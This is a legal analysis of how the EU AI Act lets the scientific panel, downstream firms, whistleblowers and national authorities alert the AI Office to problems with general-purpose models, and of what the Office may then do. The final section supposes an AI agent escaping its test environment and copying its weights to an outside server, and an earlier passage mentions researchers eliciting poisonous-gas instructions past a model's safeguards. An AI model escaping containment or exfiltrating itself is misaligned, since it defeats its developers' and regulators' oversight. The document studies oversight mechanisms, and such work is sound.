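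The panel depends on the Commission to obtain unpublished documents. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission may send a provider an information request after a "duly substantiated request" from the panel. A rapporteur must make the panel's request, and at least a third of the members (20 of 60) must authorise it. The rapporteur must show that a refusal would prevent the panel from carrying out its task and that the request goes no further than necessary.

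The AI Office has two weeks to deal with a complete request. It considers whether the documents are necessary and proportionate, and takes account of the provider's trade secrets. Even if it agrees with the rapporteur, it "may" prepare an information request for the Commission to issue, but is not obliged to. The provider then has further time to answer. If the members in the example had made a request on 15 January, the Office could have taken until 29 January to deal with it. A provider given three weeks to reply could then have taken until 19 February, ten days after the panel sent its alert.

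The AI Office gives access to the documents only to the rapporteur and the contributors, normally three members in all, and only for a limited time. The rapporteur must first declare that they will use the information only for the stated purpose, and explain how they will keep it safe. The Office can still refuse access if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality.

Three people may therefore know the decisive facts, while the alert needs the votes of at least 28 others who have not seen them. The three can try to write a summary without trade secrets, but the regulation does not specify how much the summary may reveal to other members. For an alert about biological weapons, for example, the confidential test results could be the only evidence. The other members would then have to trust their colleagues, as they often must when a subject is outside their own field.

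### Members who act on their own initiative

It is doubtful whether members who prepare an alert on their own initiative can use this power. Article 15(2) of the regulation allows a request only from a member whom the secretariat has appointed as rapporteur. Under Article 7(2), the Commission may appoint a rapporteur for each of the panel's tasks, and members may prepare alerts on their own initiative. Members who have just decided to look into a model have no rapporteur, and the regulation does not oblige the Commission to give them one.

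On the other hand, the wording does not exclude a rapporteur for such an alert. Article 68(3) of the Act lists alerting the AI Office among the panel's tasks, and the Commission can appoint a rapporteur for any of those tasks. The Commission's call for applications mentions rapporteurs for qualified alerts. Recital 163 also supports access, because immediately after describing alerts it calls for a mechanism to give the panel the information necessary for "those tasks". It would make little sense to create this mechanism partly for alerts and then withhold it from members who start an alert themselves.

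On the best reading, these members can use the power only if the Commission agrees to appoint one of them as rapporteur. They would have to tell the Commission which model they are investigating before collecting their evidence. If the Commission does not appoint anyone, the AI Office has no formal request to refuse, and so no duty to state reasons. The regulation also sets no deadline for the appointment, so the members could wait indefinitely.

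Article 91 contains a mistake that a provider might try to exploit. It allows information requests for the panel's tasks "under Article 68(2)", but that paragraph lists the qualifications of the experts, and the tasks are in paragraph 3. The implementing regulation cites the correct paragraph, and a court would probably read Article 91 the same way, since the provision would otherwise have no effect. The Digital Omnibus did not correct the error.

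The panel can also act less formally, by contributing questions to information requests that the AI Office sends to providers. It did this in autumn 2026 for requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Contributing questions does not require 20 votes or a rapporteur's request, but it is possible only when the AI Office already wants to question the provider, and it gives the panel no right to read the answers.

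### Independence from the AI Office

The AI Office may not welcome an alert. If it has read a provider's Model Report and raised no objection, an alert about the same model suggests that the Office missed something or judged the risk too leniently. It therefore matters how much influence the Office has over the panel.

The Commission has considerable influence over the panel. It chooses the members and decides whether to renew their two-year terms. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's own scientific service, provide the panel's secretariat. The secretariat proposes the rules of procedure, and the panel can adopt them only with the secretariat's agreement. The panel therefore cannot introduce a silence procedure for alerts if the secretariat objects. The secretariat also manages conflicts of interest.

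The Commission pays members only for work as rapporteurs or contributors on tasks that the AI Office has requested. Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative therefore work without pay, even if the Commission appoints one of them as rapporteur. Serious testing can take weeks, and most members have full-time jobs, so they may well choose a paid task over an unpaid investigation, even if nobody at the Office discourages them from investigating.

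The law also protects the members' independence. Under Article 68(4), members may neither "seek nor take instructions from anyone" in their tasks, including the AI Office. The Office has no veto over an alert that 31 members support, and must provide the interface through which they send it. The Commission appoints the chair, but on the panel's recommendation.

The rules on dismissal could protect panel members better. The regulation allows the Commission to dismiss a member who resigns or no longer meets the conditions on independence and confidentiality. The call for applications adds a much vaguer ground, which covers members who are "no longer capable of contributing effectively". The regulation should prevail if the two conflict, but a member who hopes for a second term may still prefer not to test whether it does, since the Commission can decline to renew the term.

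### Independence from AI companies

Under the regulation, a member may not be an employee of a provider of AI systems or models, or have a contract with one "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The Commission's call goes further and bans all contracts with providers.

Taken literally, the stricter version would exclude many academics. A professor whose university has built its own AI assistant would count as an employee of a provider, since public bodies can be providers. The qualification in the regulation avoids this result but gives the Commission discretion over contracts that matter more, such as paid advice to a large model provider.

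The ban covers the member's own contracts but does not expressly cover those of the member's employer. For example, a member might work for a non-profit that tests unreleased models for a large AI company. The member would have no contract with the AI company, although the company's payments may fund their salary. At least one member, Marius Hobbhahn, comes from an organisation that does such testing. He co-founded Apollo Research, which tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 before their release.

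The Commission's declaration form should reveal such ties. It covers jobs, consultancy and unpaid posts in the previous five years, and support received by the member or "the research entity to which you belong", as well as shares, patents and the interests of close relatives. The Commission publishes each member's declaration. A declared interest does not automatically disqualify a candidate. If the Commission finds a conflict, it must reject the candidate or restrict their role, for instance by keeping them out of the drafting or the vote. If it appoints someone from a testing organisation, it has therefore either found no conflict or considered restrictions sufficient.

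The Irish Council for Civil Liberties rejects this approach in its submission *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*. It quotes David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, who argued that a conflict of interest "cannot be managed" and must be eliminated. The Council also warns that providers could challenge decisions in which experts with conflicts took part. Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, takes the opposite view in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, arguing that leading experts often have ties to industry, such as contracts to test models for weaknesses, and that this need not be a problem.

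Zenner has the stronger case on alerts. An alert is not itself a decision, and a member with a conflict of interest has only one of 60 votes. People who have tested unreleased models are also among the most likely to recognise a dangerous result. The Council's objection is more persuasive for rapporteurs, who can read a provider's secrets and choose what to tell the rest of the panel. A conflicted member could also do harm by staying silent about a risk, and a published declaration does little to prevent that.

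The Commission looks more closely at the independence of experts it appoints to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can choose panel members for this work without a new call. Under its 2026 regulation on proceedings against model providers, it must consider these experts' contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can also object to an evaluator's independence, but it has no similar right against a panel member who votes on an alert.

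### What members may use from their other work

Panel members who test AI models professionally may be unable to share some of what they learn with the panel. AI companies usually require their testers to sign confidentiality agreements, and neither the Act nor the regulation expressly releases panel members from them. For example, a member who learns through such work that an unreleased model can help plan a cyberattack may be unable to include this in a draft alert or explain that it is why they support another member's draft.

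To get around this, the member can wait for the release and try to reproduce the result through the public interface. If the provider has signed the Code of Practice, its Model Report must include any reports from outside evaluators, so the AI Office may already have the finding. The member might also be able to use the Commission's whistleblower tool, which would inform the Office but still leave the other members without the evidence they need for an alert.

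Members also may not reveal confidential information from their work on the panel, so they cannot tell their employer what a provider's documents contain. Members who evaluate a model for the Commission may get as much access as the provider's own staff, but they too have to protect what they learn. The AI Office would receive the results of the evaluation anyway, so an alert would be useful mainly if the Office did nothing with them. The confidentiality rules could then make it hard for the evaluator to persuade 30 colleagues.

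### What the provider and the public can see

The provider has no right to comment before the panel votes, and it may never see the alert. If the Commission later brings a case that could lead to a fine, the provider can ask for access to the file. According to the Commission, this access excludes the panel's confidential information, correspondence and internal documents, but the Commission may still disclose what it needs to prove an infringement. The provider could therefore see the test results in an alert, though the drafts and discussion behind them should stay private.

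A downstream complaint is less protected, since the accused provider's outside lawyers and experts can normally read it in full. So a firm that fears retaliation might prefer to give its evidence to a panel member. If the panel adopted the evidence as its own, the firm's name might not appear in the alert. It is less certain that the firm's original documents would be protected if the panel forwarded them to the AI Office.

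The regulation does not clearly require anyone to publish alerts. The secretariat must publish the panel's "opinions or recommendations", except where they would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests. The Commission's call lists "recommendations, opinions or qualified alerts" separately, which suggests that this duty does not cover alerts. However, an alert is arguably a kind of opinion, especially as the regulation requires the panel to work transparently.

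An alert that the AI Office closes without using its powers could remain almost unknown. The Office has to inform the AI Board before it uses its powers, but not when it decides against using them, so the member states might never hear of the alert. The lack of a published alert is also weak evidence that the panel has not sent one. A journalist could request a copy under the EU's law on access to documents, though the Commission could refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation.

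The panel's rules of procedure could settle some of these questions, and the regulation requires the secretariat to publish them without undue delay. The Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, has the list of members and their declarations but no rules of procedure. The Commission's report on the panel's meeting later that month does not mention that the panel adopted any. By contrast, the Advisory Forum, a separate body that represents industry, academia and civil society, adopted its own rules on 16 November, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

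The panel can issue an alert without these rules, because the regulation already sets the required majority and contents. But until the rules are public, outsiders cannot know whether silence counts as consent, how the panel counts members who must abstain, or how much of a confidential document the other members may see before they vote.

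## What the AI Office may do once told, and whether it must act

When the AI Office receives a downstream complaint or a qualified alert about a model, it has to find out whether the claim is right. The Commission can question the model provider, test the model, request changes, and fine a provider that has broken the Act. Some of these powers require an infringement, so they suit a complaint better than an alert about a dangerous model whose provider has followed the rules.

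### Questions to the provider

The Office can begin with a "structured dialogue", which the Act mentions but does not define. A provider does not risk a fine merely by declining to take part. A stronger option is an information request under Article 91, with which the European Commission can demand the documents that a provider must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. After the Porto firm's complaint, the Commission could ask for the provider's tests of the October update and its internal messages about the patient in intensive care. The Commission can fine a provider for a false answer even if the complaint turns out to be wrong.

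The Office can send an Article 91 request only to the provider of the model concerned. Logs from other firms that use the same model might show whether the fault lies in the model or in the Porto firm's instructions, but the Office would have to ask those firms to share them voluntarily.

An alert broadens what the Commission may ask about. Its ordinary requests must serve to assess compliance, but after an alert, Article 90 lets it use its powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter". The matter can be a danger that breaks no rule, such as the model's answers about poisonous gas.

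### Tests of the model

The Office can also evaluate a model itself, after consulting the AI Board. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can do so to assess compliance if the answers to its information requests are insufficient, or to investigate the systemic risks of a systemic-risk model, "in particular following a qualified alert". The Office must therefore usually request information from the provider before it evaluates a model because of a complaint, but it can evaluate a model without this step after an alert about a systemic risk.

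The Commission's 2026 regulation on proceedings lets it request access to a model, including its source code, its weights and the computers that run it. BSA, a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed third-party access to weights because of the risk of theft. BSA (2026) also wanted a compulsory dialogue before any request for access. The adopted regulation doesn't rule out third-party access to weights or require a dialogue first.

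By contrast, Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, asked for the regulation to provide explicitly for access to versions of a model without its safeguards. The final text does not mention such versions, but its list of kinds of access is open-ended. For the chemistry question, testing a version without safeguards would show what the model can explain, and testing the released version would show how easily a user can get that explanation.

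CCIA Europe (2026), which represents technology companies, argued that using scientific panel members as evaluators could compromise impartiality, since the panel also issues the alerts. A member who voted for an alert has some interest in proving it right, but may also be the person best able to reproduce the fault.

### Measures and fines

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission "request" that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In practice these requests are close to orders, because the Commission can fine a provider that ignores them. It can request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A request for withdrawal does not require such a finding, but it must be "necessary and appropriate", and a court would expect strong evidence for it.

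The first of these powers does not mention Article 55, which contains the duty to report serious incidents. On a literal reading, the Commission could fine the Porto firm's supplier for hiding the incident but could not request that it file the report. Recital 164, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, suggests a wider reading, because it describes requests for measures as a way to enforce "the obligations" without excluding Article 55. Either way, the Commission could obtain the missing facts through an information request.

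A provider of a systemic-risk model can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue. If the Commission makes them binding, it can declare that there are no further grounds for action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle a case without a finding that they broke the rules. A settlement could fix a dangerous model quickly. But if the Commission settles before it opens fining proceedings, a complainant has no right to a hearing on the outcome.

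The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage matters only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. He also gives a lower maximum, of 1% or €7.5 million, for providers that do not answer questions or allow access. However, the European Commission's *Article 101* has a single maximum for all four grounds:

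- infringing the relevant provisions of the Act
- not answering an information request, or answering it incorrectly
- not carrying out a requested measure
- not giving access for an evaluation.

The Commission can fine a provider only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Danger alone is not a ground for a fine, so an alert about a provider that has complied with the Act can lead to one only if the provider then obstructs the Commission.

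It is doubtful whether the Commission can impose daily penalties on a model provider that keeps delaying. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", but Uuk pointed out that neither the Act nor the draft regulation gave the grounds, procedure or maximum for them. The final regulation sets only time limits. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* mentions new daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, but these fall under the Office's powers over AI systems.

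### Urgent orders

The Commission may open proceedings that could lead to a fine. Before it does so, it may also order interim measures in urgent cases under Article 5(3) of its regulation on proceedings, for instance to keep a model off the market. It may order them only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act (a prima facie infringement).

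The Porto firm's complaint might meet both conditions. An alert about the poisonous-gas answers would meet the first, but if the provider had assessed and limited the risk as the Act requires, there would be no infringement to support an order. The Commission would then have to use Article 93 to ask the provider to restrict the model.

CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to delete the power, arguing that the Act allows such orders only for AI systems and that an implementing regulation cannot add to the Act. Uuk supported the power because failures in a model can spread quickly to the products built on it. Uuk also asked the Commission to make the power available after proceedings open. The Commission kept the power but limited it to the time before proceedings.

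CCIA Europe's legal argument is serious. The regulation is based on two provisions of the Act that authorise detailed rules for evaluations and fining proceedings, and neither mentions interim measures. A provider could raise this in court if the Commission ordered its model off the market. Such an order would also hurt firms that depend on the model. If the Porto firm's complaint led to one, the firm would have to find another model or switch off its assistant.

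### Classification after an alert

The Commission can also respond to an alert by designating the model as a systemic-risk model. In the European Commission's text of Article 52(4), it may do this "ex officio", meaning on its own initiative, or after an alert under point (a) of Article 90(1), which concerns a concrete risk. The reference to point (a) is unexpected, and may be an error, because alerts about classification fall under point (b).

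Article 52(4)'s reference to alerts under point (a) may be a drafting error, but it makes some sense as it stands. A model above the compute threshold is already in the systemic-risk class, and if its provider has not notified the Commission, Article 52(1) separately allows designation. Article 52(4) is therefore needed mainly for models below the threshold, and a concrete risk is a good reason to examine such a model. The reference does not, however, cover an alert under point (b) about a smaller model with equivalent capabilities.

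The omission should rarely matter, because the Commission can read such an alert and then designate the model on its own initiative. A provider would therefore gain little by proving that the panel had used the wrong ground.

Article 92 contains the same reference to point (a), and there it could cause more trouble. Under that Article, the Office can investigate systemic risks only in "models with systemic risk". If the panel suspects that a smaller model belongs in that class, the Office may need to test the model before deciding, but the provider could object that the model is not yet in the class. The Office could answer that Article 90(2) allows it to use its powers to assess any matter in an alert. The panel can make this dispute less likely by citing both grounds whenever the facts support them.

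A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation under Article 52(4), but only after six months and with new reasons.

### What the Office owes the sender

The European Commission's regulation on the panel requires the Office to evaluate every alert and either launch a measure under Articles 91 to 93 or close the alert. This duty is easy to satisfy, since a single information request counts as a measure. Nothing obliges the Office to follow up on the answer.

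Designation is not a measure under Articles 91 to 93. So if the Office agreed with an alert that a model belonged in the systemic-risk class, and had all the information it needed, it would apparently still have to close the alert. A panel that received no reasons might not know whether the Office had rejected its alert until the Commission published the designation.

The Act guarantees complainants less. Article 89(2) does not state what the Office must do with a complaint. Article 85, the general complaint procedure for AI systems, goes a little further by requiring the authorities to take complaints into account. On its page about the downstream channel, the European Commission commits only to examining the information and notifying firms whose complaints the Office cannot accept. It sets no deadline and does not commit to telling senders of eligible complaints the outcome.

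Articles 89(1) and 90(2) permit action without requiring it. Under Article 89(1), in the Future of Life Institute's copy, the Office "may take the necessary actions" to monitor providers. Under Article 90(2), the Commission "may exercise the powers" after an alert. The Commission still cannot decide arbitrarily, because EU law requires it to examine the facts carefully and impartially. But a sender who believes that the Office has misused its discretion needs a way to challenge it.

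### Remedies for a downstream provider

The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union provides for two court actions. Article 265 allows an action against an institution that unlawfully fails to act. The firm must first formally call on the Commission to act. If it did so on 1 March 2027, the Commission would have until 1 May to define its position, and the firm would then have two more months to sue. Article 263 allows an action to annul a decision if the decision has binding legal effects and affects the firm closely enough. The firm must normally bring this action within two months as well.

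Neither action can force the Commission to fine a provider. A firm could at most ask for an answer to its complaint. A letter explaining that the Office will not investigate would normally end a case about failure to act, and the firm would then have to show that it could challenge the letter.

EU competition law helps complainants by requiring the Commission to issue a decision when it rejects a formal complaint. In *Automec* (1992), the court now called the General Court held that the Commission can set priorities among such complaints but must examine them carefully and give reasons. The AI rules do not require a decision when a complaint is rejected, so the Court of Justice may instead follow *Commission v T-Mobile Austria* (2005), which held that a mobile operator could not challenge the Commission's refusal to act against Austria over licence fees.

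The firm's chances would depend on how the Office had handled its complaint:

| What the Office does | Possible action | Likely prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Never replies | Failure to act | Uncertain; success would probably bring only a reply |
| Rejects the complaint as ineligible | Annulment | Fairly good, because the firm can argue that the Office denied it a right under Article 89(2) |
| Writes that it will not investigate | Annulment | Poor if the court follows *T-Mobile Austria* |
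| Closes fining proceedings without hearing the firm | Annulment | Good, because the regulation guarantees a hearing |
| Closes them after hearing the firm | Annulment | Weak unless the Office made a clear error |

Even a firm that wins in court usually gets only a new examination of its complaint. These cases often take more than a year, and a small company may not be able to afford one. The provider may have replaced the model by the time the court rules.

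For most firms, the most realistic remedy when the Commission does not respond is a complaint to the European Ombudsman, which is free and does not require a lawyer. The Ombudsman investigates maladministration by EU institutions, such as unreasonable delay or failure to answer letters. The firm must contact the Commission first and complain within two years of learning the facts. The Ombudsman can inspect the Commission's file and recommend that it reply or explain itself, but cannot order it to investigate a model. The Commission seems to expect such cases, since PPC Land found that the privacy statement for the complaint channel allows files to be shared in connection with complaints to the Ombudsman.

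A firm can also take its evidence to a national authority, which may ask the Commission to act under Article 88 if this is necessary for the authority's work. The Commission does not have to agree, but it may find a request from another public authority harder to ignore than one from a firm.

### Remedies for the panel

The panel has a clearer right to a decision than a complainant does, but it probably cannot enforce that right in court. With a few exceptions, only institutions, member states, and natural or legal persons can bring these actions. The panel is an expert group without legal personality, and none of the exceptions cover it. An individual member could try to sue, but the alert comes from the panel as a whole, and closing it does not change that member's legal position.

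A member state or the European Parliament could sue more easily, because neither has to show that the failure affects it personally. If the Office left an alert unanswered after the two weeks, the court could declare that the Office had failed in its duty, but it could not decide for the Office whether to investigate. The larger difficulty is that governments and the Parliament might not know about the alert.

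Individual panel members who are EU citizens or live in the EU can complain to the Ombudsman about a missed deadline, as long as they disclose nothing confidential. If the Office closes an alert, the panel can gather more evidence and send another, which is likely to work better than either legal remedy.

### Arguments for and against the discretion

With 145 staff, the Office cannot investigate everything. If it had to investigate every complaint, any firm with an AI product, including a competitor of the company it accused, could decide how the Office spent its time. An investigation also costs the provider money and may expose its secrets, even if the allegation is weak. CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to have still more discretion, and argued that it should be able to close fining proceedings on the evidence it has, without first hearing the complainant.

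Uuk defended the hearing, arguing that downstream providers bear much of the cost of unsafe models and have little commercial power to challenge the companies that make them, and the Commission kept it. But firms that depend on these models do not always want the regulator to have more freedom. In its *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026), the Actuarial Association of Europe supported scrutiny of models that insurers and pension providers use, but asked for limits on reopening closed cases to give providers more certainty. The final text lets the Commission reopen a case if the systemic risks change significantly, and sets no deadline for doing so.

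The need to set priorities justifies giving the AI Office discretion over complaints more than over alerts. A single firm can send a complaint, whereas an alert needs the support of a majority of the panel. Alerts are therefore likely to be rare, and the Office could explain its decision on each one without much extra work. The Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) proposed that the Office publish a summary of each decision, with trade secrets removed. The Commission did not include this in the regulation.

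The Office would still take a risk if it closed a well-founded alert without explanation. Dozens of experts would know about the warning, and if the model later caused serious harm, the Office would have to explain why it had not acted.

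## Which problems each channel can carry to the AI Office

The AI Office can act on a warning only if someone who knows about the problem can report it. Customers of a model provider notice some problems, scientists notice others, and a few are visible only to the provider's staff. The Act therefore has channels for staff, the public and national authorities as well as downstream providers and the scientific panel.

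Information from outsiders supplements self-reporting if it adds to what the provider has reported, and bypasses self-reporting if the AI Office learns of the problem without the provider. In the Porto firm's tests, for example, the updated model failed to advise emergency care 42 times in 100. If the provider had already reported a minor fault in the update, these results would supplement its report by showing how serious the fault was. If the provider had reported nothing, the results would bypass self-reporting.

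The firm would not know which of the two it was doing, because incident reports are confidential. The Office can also seldom bypass the provider completely. It can hear about a problem from outsiders, but it often needs the provider's records to prove an infringement. Once the Office asks for them, the provider knows about the investigation and chooses what to hand over, though it risks a fine if it misleads the Commission.

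### Channels for staff, the public and national authorities

Since November 2025, the AI Office has run an anonymous whistleblower tool for people with a professional connection to a model provider. They include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days, to say within 14 whether it can handle the case, and to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. A downstream provider that complains under its own name gets no such deadlines.

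Three staff members receive all reports sent through the AI Office's whistleblowing tool, and they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties, according to *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). AIWI supports people inside AI companies and gave the Office some advice on the tool's policies. It found the safeguards promising but could not verify them in practice.

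Article 87 extends the EU's Whistleblower Directive to infringements of the AI Act and has applied since 2 August 2026. The Directive prohibits employers from dismissing, demoting or otherwise punishing someone for reporting, and an employer accused of this must prove that the report was not the reason. The whistleblower needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and concerned a breach. The Future of Life Institute notes that the protection also covers suppliers, job applicants and former workers, but only if EU law governs the professional relationship. An engineer in California can use the tool, as AIWI points out, but does not get the Directive's protection. This is a serious weakness because several of the largest model providers are American.

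The tool also accepts reports that fall outside the Directive's protection. The Commission welcomes information on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", whereas the Directive covers breaches of the law. An employee who reports a dangerous but lawful model may therefore be protected only by anonymity.

The AI Office's tool for public complaints under Article 85 covers only the AI systems it supervises directly. Under the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these are mainly systems built on a model from the same provider or another company in its group, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The Office also supervises AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines, such as Instagram and Google Search. National authorities still supervise some systems in areas such as policing, finance and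 the courts.

Complaints will at first mostly concern prohibited practices and transparency, because the tool does not cover model providers' duties and the high-risk rules do not apply yet. Since 2 December 2026, for instance, a user has been able to report a chatbot that produces sexual images of real people without their consent and lacks reasonable safeguards against doing so.

Such a complaint could still lead the Office to information about the model. After an Article 85 complaint, the Office can inspect the company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. It may use what it collects only "for the purpose of this Regulation", which here means the whole AI Act. So if an inspection of the chatbot turned up an email about a concealed incident, the Office could apparently use it as evidence in a case about the model. But a company that develops its models in California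 may have little for the Office to inspect in Europe.

National authorities supervise most other AI products. They can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model, but Article 88(2), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets no deadline for a reply. If the request concerns an AI system that the Office supervises, the Office must within four months either announce that it will act or explain why it won't.

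Some information reaches the Commission without such a request. If a national authority finds that a risky product breaks the Act and the problem extends beyond its country, it must inform the Commission. If the maker then fails to correct the product, the authority must restrict it and describe the supply chain in its notice, which should identify the model inside the product.

### Five problems and the channels open to them

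In the table, a public complaint means one under Article 85, whether to the AI Office or to a national authority.

| Problem | Downstream complaint | Qualified alert | Whistleblower tool | Public complaint | National authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreported serious incident in a customer's product | Yes | Only if the risk extends across the EU | Yes | About the product only | Can ask the Commission to act |
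| Model above the compute threshold that its provider never notified | Outside the official channel | Yes | Yes, with the best evidence | No | Unlikely to know |
| Missing documentation for customers | Yes | No | Yes | No | May discover it while investigating a product |
| Dangerous capability found by outside researchers | Only if a firm can identify a breach | Yes | Only with a professional connection to the provider | Rarely | Can ask the Commission if a product is affected |
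| Incident in the laboratory before release | No | Doubtful | Yes | No | Unlikely to know |

### A serious incident in a customer's product

The patient with the infected jaw and her dental practice learn of the harm first, then tell the Porto firm. The Office can establish a good deal without the provider's help, using the firm's logs, test runs and email and its own record of incident reports.

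The Office needs information from inside the provider to find out what happened to the Porto firm's email and whether other customers had sent similar ones. Each customer knows only its own case, while the provider may have twenty such emails. An employee in the provider's support department could send them through the whistleblower tool, which would make it hard for the provider to deny that it knew about the problem. An engineer at the Porto firm might also try the tool, arguing that the supply contract gives her a professional connection to the provider. It is uncertain whether the Office would agree, and she knows little about the provider's internal practices.

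A single missed infection would hardly justify an alert from the scientific panel, but a model update that made AI medical assistants across Europe miss emergencies might justify one. Panel members could repeat the firm's tests if the provider still offered both versions of the model.

The patient can complain to a Portuguese authority about the assistant. That authority has power over the product but not over the model provider, so it might order the Porto firm to correct a fault the firm did not cause. The Commission would investigate the model provider only if the authority or the firm persuaded it to.

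### A model that its provider never notified

The people who plan a training run are the first to know that a model will pass the threshold of 10^25 operations. Staff at the cloud company renting out the chips may also suspect it. Suppose an invoice shows that a developer rented 16,000 chips for 60 days, each able to carry out 400 trillion useful operations a second. The chips could have performed about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, more than three times the threshold. But the developer may have trained several smaller models or used some of the chips to answer customers' questions, so the invoice alone doesn't prove a breach.

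The training logs would be enough to decide the question, and an employee could attach them to a whistleblower report. The Office would then have the main evidence before it contacted the provider, but the Commission would still have to hear the provider's defence before imposing a fine.

Customers rarely have such records, and the downstream channel does not cover the duty to notify. If the scientific panel issued an alert based on a public estimate, the Office would probably ask the provider for the exact figures. If these confirm the estimate, the Office can insist on the Model Report or an equivalent account, and on future incident reports. The alert would thus bring the model into the self-reporting system, and the Office would then depend on the provider for much of what it learned about the model.

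### Missing documentation for customers

A customer that requests a model's documentation and receives nothing can prove most of its case with its contract and emails. The provider would have to show that it sent the documents or was not required to, for example because the model is open-source and not classified as posing systemic risk. The Office depends less on the provider's evidence for this problem than for the other four.

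Downstream complaints about documentation can cover the largest number of models, because the documentation duty extends to many models outside the systemic-risk class. The Office receives no routine reports about those models, so unless it requests information itself, it may not learn that a document is missing until a downstream provider complains.

False documentation is much harder to prove. Suppose the provider's documents say the model performs equally well in English and Portuguese, but the Porto firm gets far worse results in Portuguese. The firm can show the difference in its own product, but the provider can blame the firm's instructions. To find out whether the provider knew its statement was false, the Office would need the original test results, from the provider or a whistleblower.

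The panel has little reason to issue an alert about a missing document, because its absence is not in itself a concrete risk at Union level. A national authority may discover that the document is missing if it asks a firm how its product works and the firm cannot answer without its supplier's documents.

### A dangerous capability found by outside researchers

Researchers can prove a lot about a model without its provider's help. For example, if they get the model to explain how to make a poisonous gas, they can record the messages, the model version and the number of successful attempts, and an expert can check whether the instructions would work. If anyone can download the model, others can repeat the test even after the provider has withdrawn it.

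Researchers who find a weakness in a model usually cannot find out whether the provider already knew about it. If the provider's Model Report describes the same weakness, their results supplement the report, perhaps by showing that the safeguards are easier to get around than the provider believed. If the report omits the weakness, their results give the AI Office information it would not get from the report. Only the AI Office can compare the results with the report, so researchers may spend weeks documenting a weakness that the office has known about for months.

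The Act does not prevent researchers from publishing such a result, but the details could help someone make the gas. Researchers can instead warn the provider privately, which may be the quickest way to get the weakness fixed, but the Office may then never learn of it. The provider's terms of use may also forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and Articles 89 and 90 do not protect a researcher whose account the provider closes.

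Researchers do not qualify as complainants merely by testing a model. Their university might qualify if it runs its own AI assistant, but it would have to identify an infringement. The same requirement would apply to anyone who made a public complaint.

Researchers whom the provider hires to test its model can use the whistleblower tool, but they have usually signed a confidentiality agreement. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Directive allows whistleblowers to disclose trade secrets only if doing so is necessary to expose a violation and serves the public interest. A tester who learns that the provider left a dangerous result out of its Model Report therefore has a stronger claim to protection than one who finds a danger that the provider has handled lawfully.

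### How outsiders can get evidence to the panel

For most independent researchers, the panel is the best formal route, but they have no right to demand an alert. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page links to the members' biographies but gives no address for outside evidence, so a researcher has to write to a member who works in the relevant field. The member may test the claim and use it in a draft alert. The rule against taking instructions does not stop members from accepting evidence.

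An academic who studies AI safety may already know a member of the scientific panel or be one. A nurse who has noticed a pattern of bad medical advice from an AI model will have more trouble working out whom to contact. The panel could help people like the nurse by holding a hearing.

Anyone who writes to a panel member needs evidence that others can check, because the member has to persuade a majority of the panel. A record of fifty attempts, with the date, settings and exact messages, is much more useful than one screenshot. A user's screenshot can still prompt a member to run tests, though the provider may have changed the model by then. The sender has no right to learn whether the panel issued an alert.

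Provider employees have more reason to be careful about where they report a problem. The Directive protects people who report through the company's own channel or to the competent authorities and, only under certain conditions, people who go public. A private email to a panel member may not qualify for protection, so an employee would be safer using the whistleblower tool, even if the panel member understands the subject better.

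Evidence can also reach panel members through a national authority. Under the European Commission's regulation on the panel, an authority investigating a product can request the panel's help. The AI Office must decide within two weeks of receiving the full request and explain any refusal. If it agrees, the Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors.

This would give the members a rapporteur, which they may lack when they prepare an alert on their own, and so a way to seek the provider's documents. They could not simply copy documents requested for another purpose into an alert, but what they learned might persuade them to test the model themselves, and they could include the results in an alert.

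### An incident in the laboratory before release

Suppose an AI agent escapes from its test environment during the development of a new model and copies the model's weights to an outside server. Engineers delete the copy the same night. They are the first to know about the incident, and the proof is in the company's logs. No customer has used the model, and no outsider can test it. A panel member who heard about the escape through outside testing work would probably be unable to tell the other members.

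Even if the panel obtained the logs, it might not be able to issue an alert. Article 3(63) of the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release from the definition of a general-purpose AI model, so a provider could argue that the escaped model was not yet covered. But the duty to notify can apply before training begins, which suggests that the Act can cover models before their release. The panel would have a stronger case for an alert if it could reproduce the dangerous behaviour in a model already on the market.

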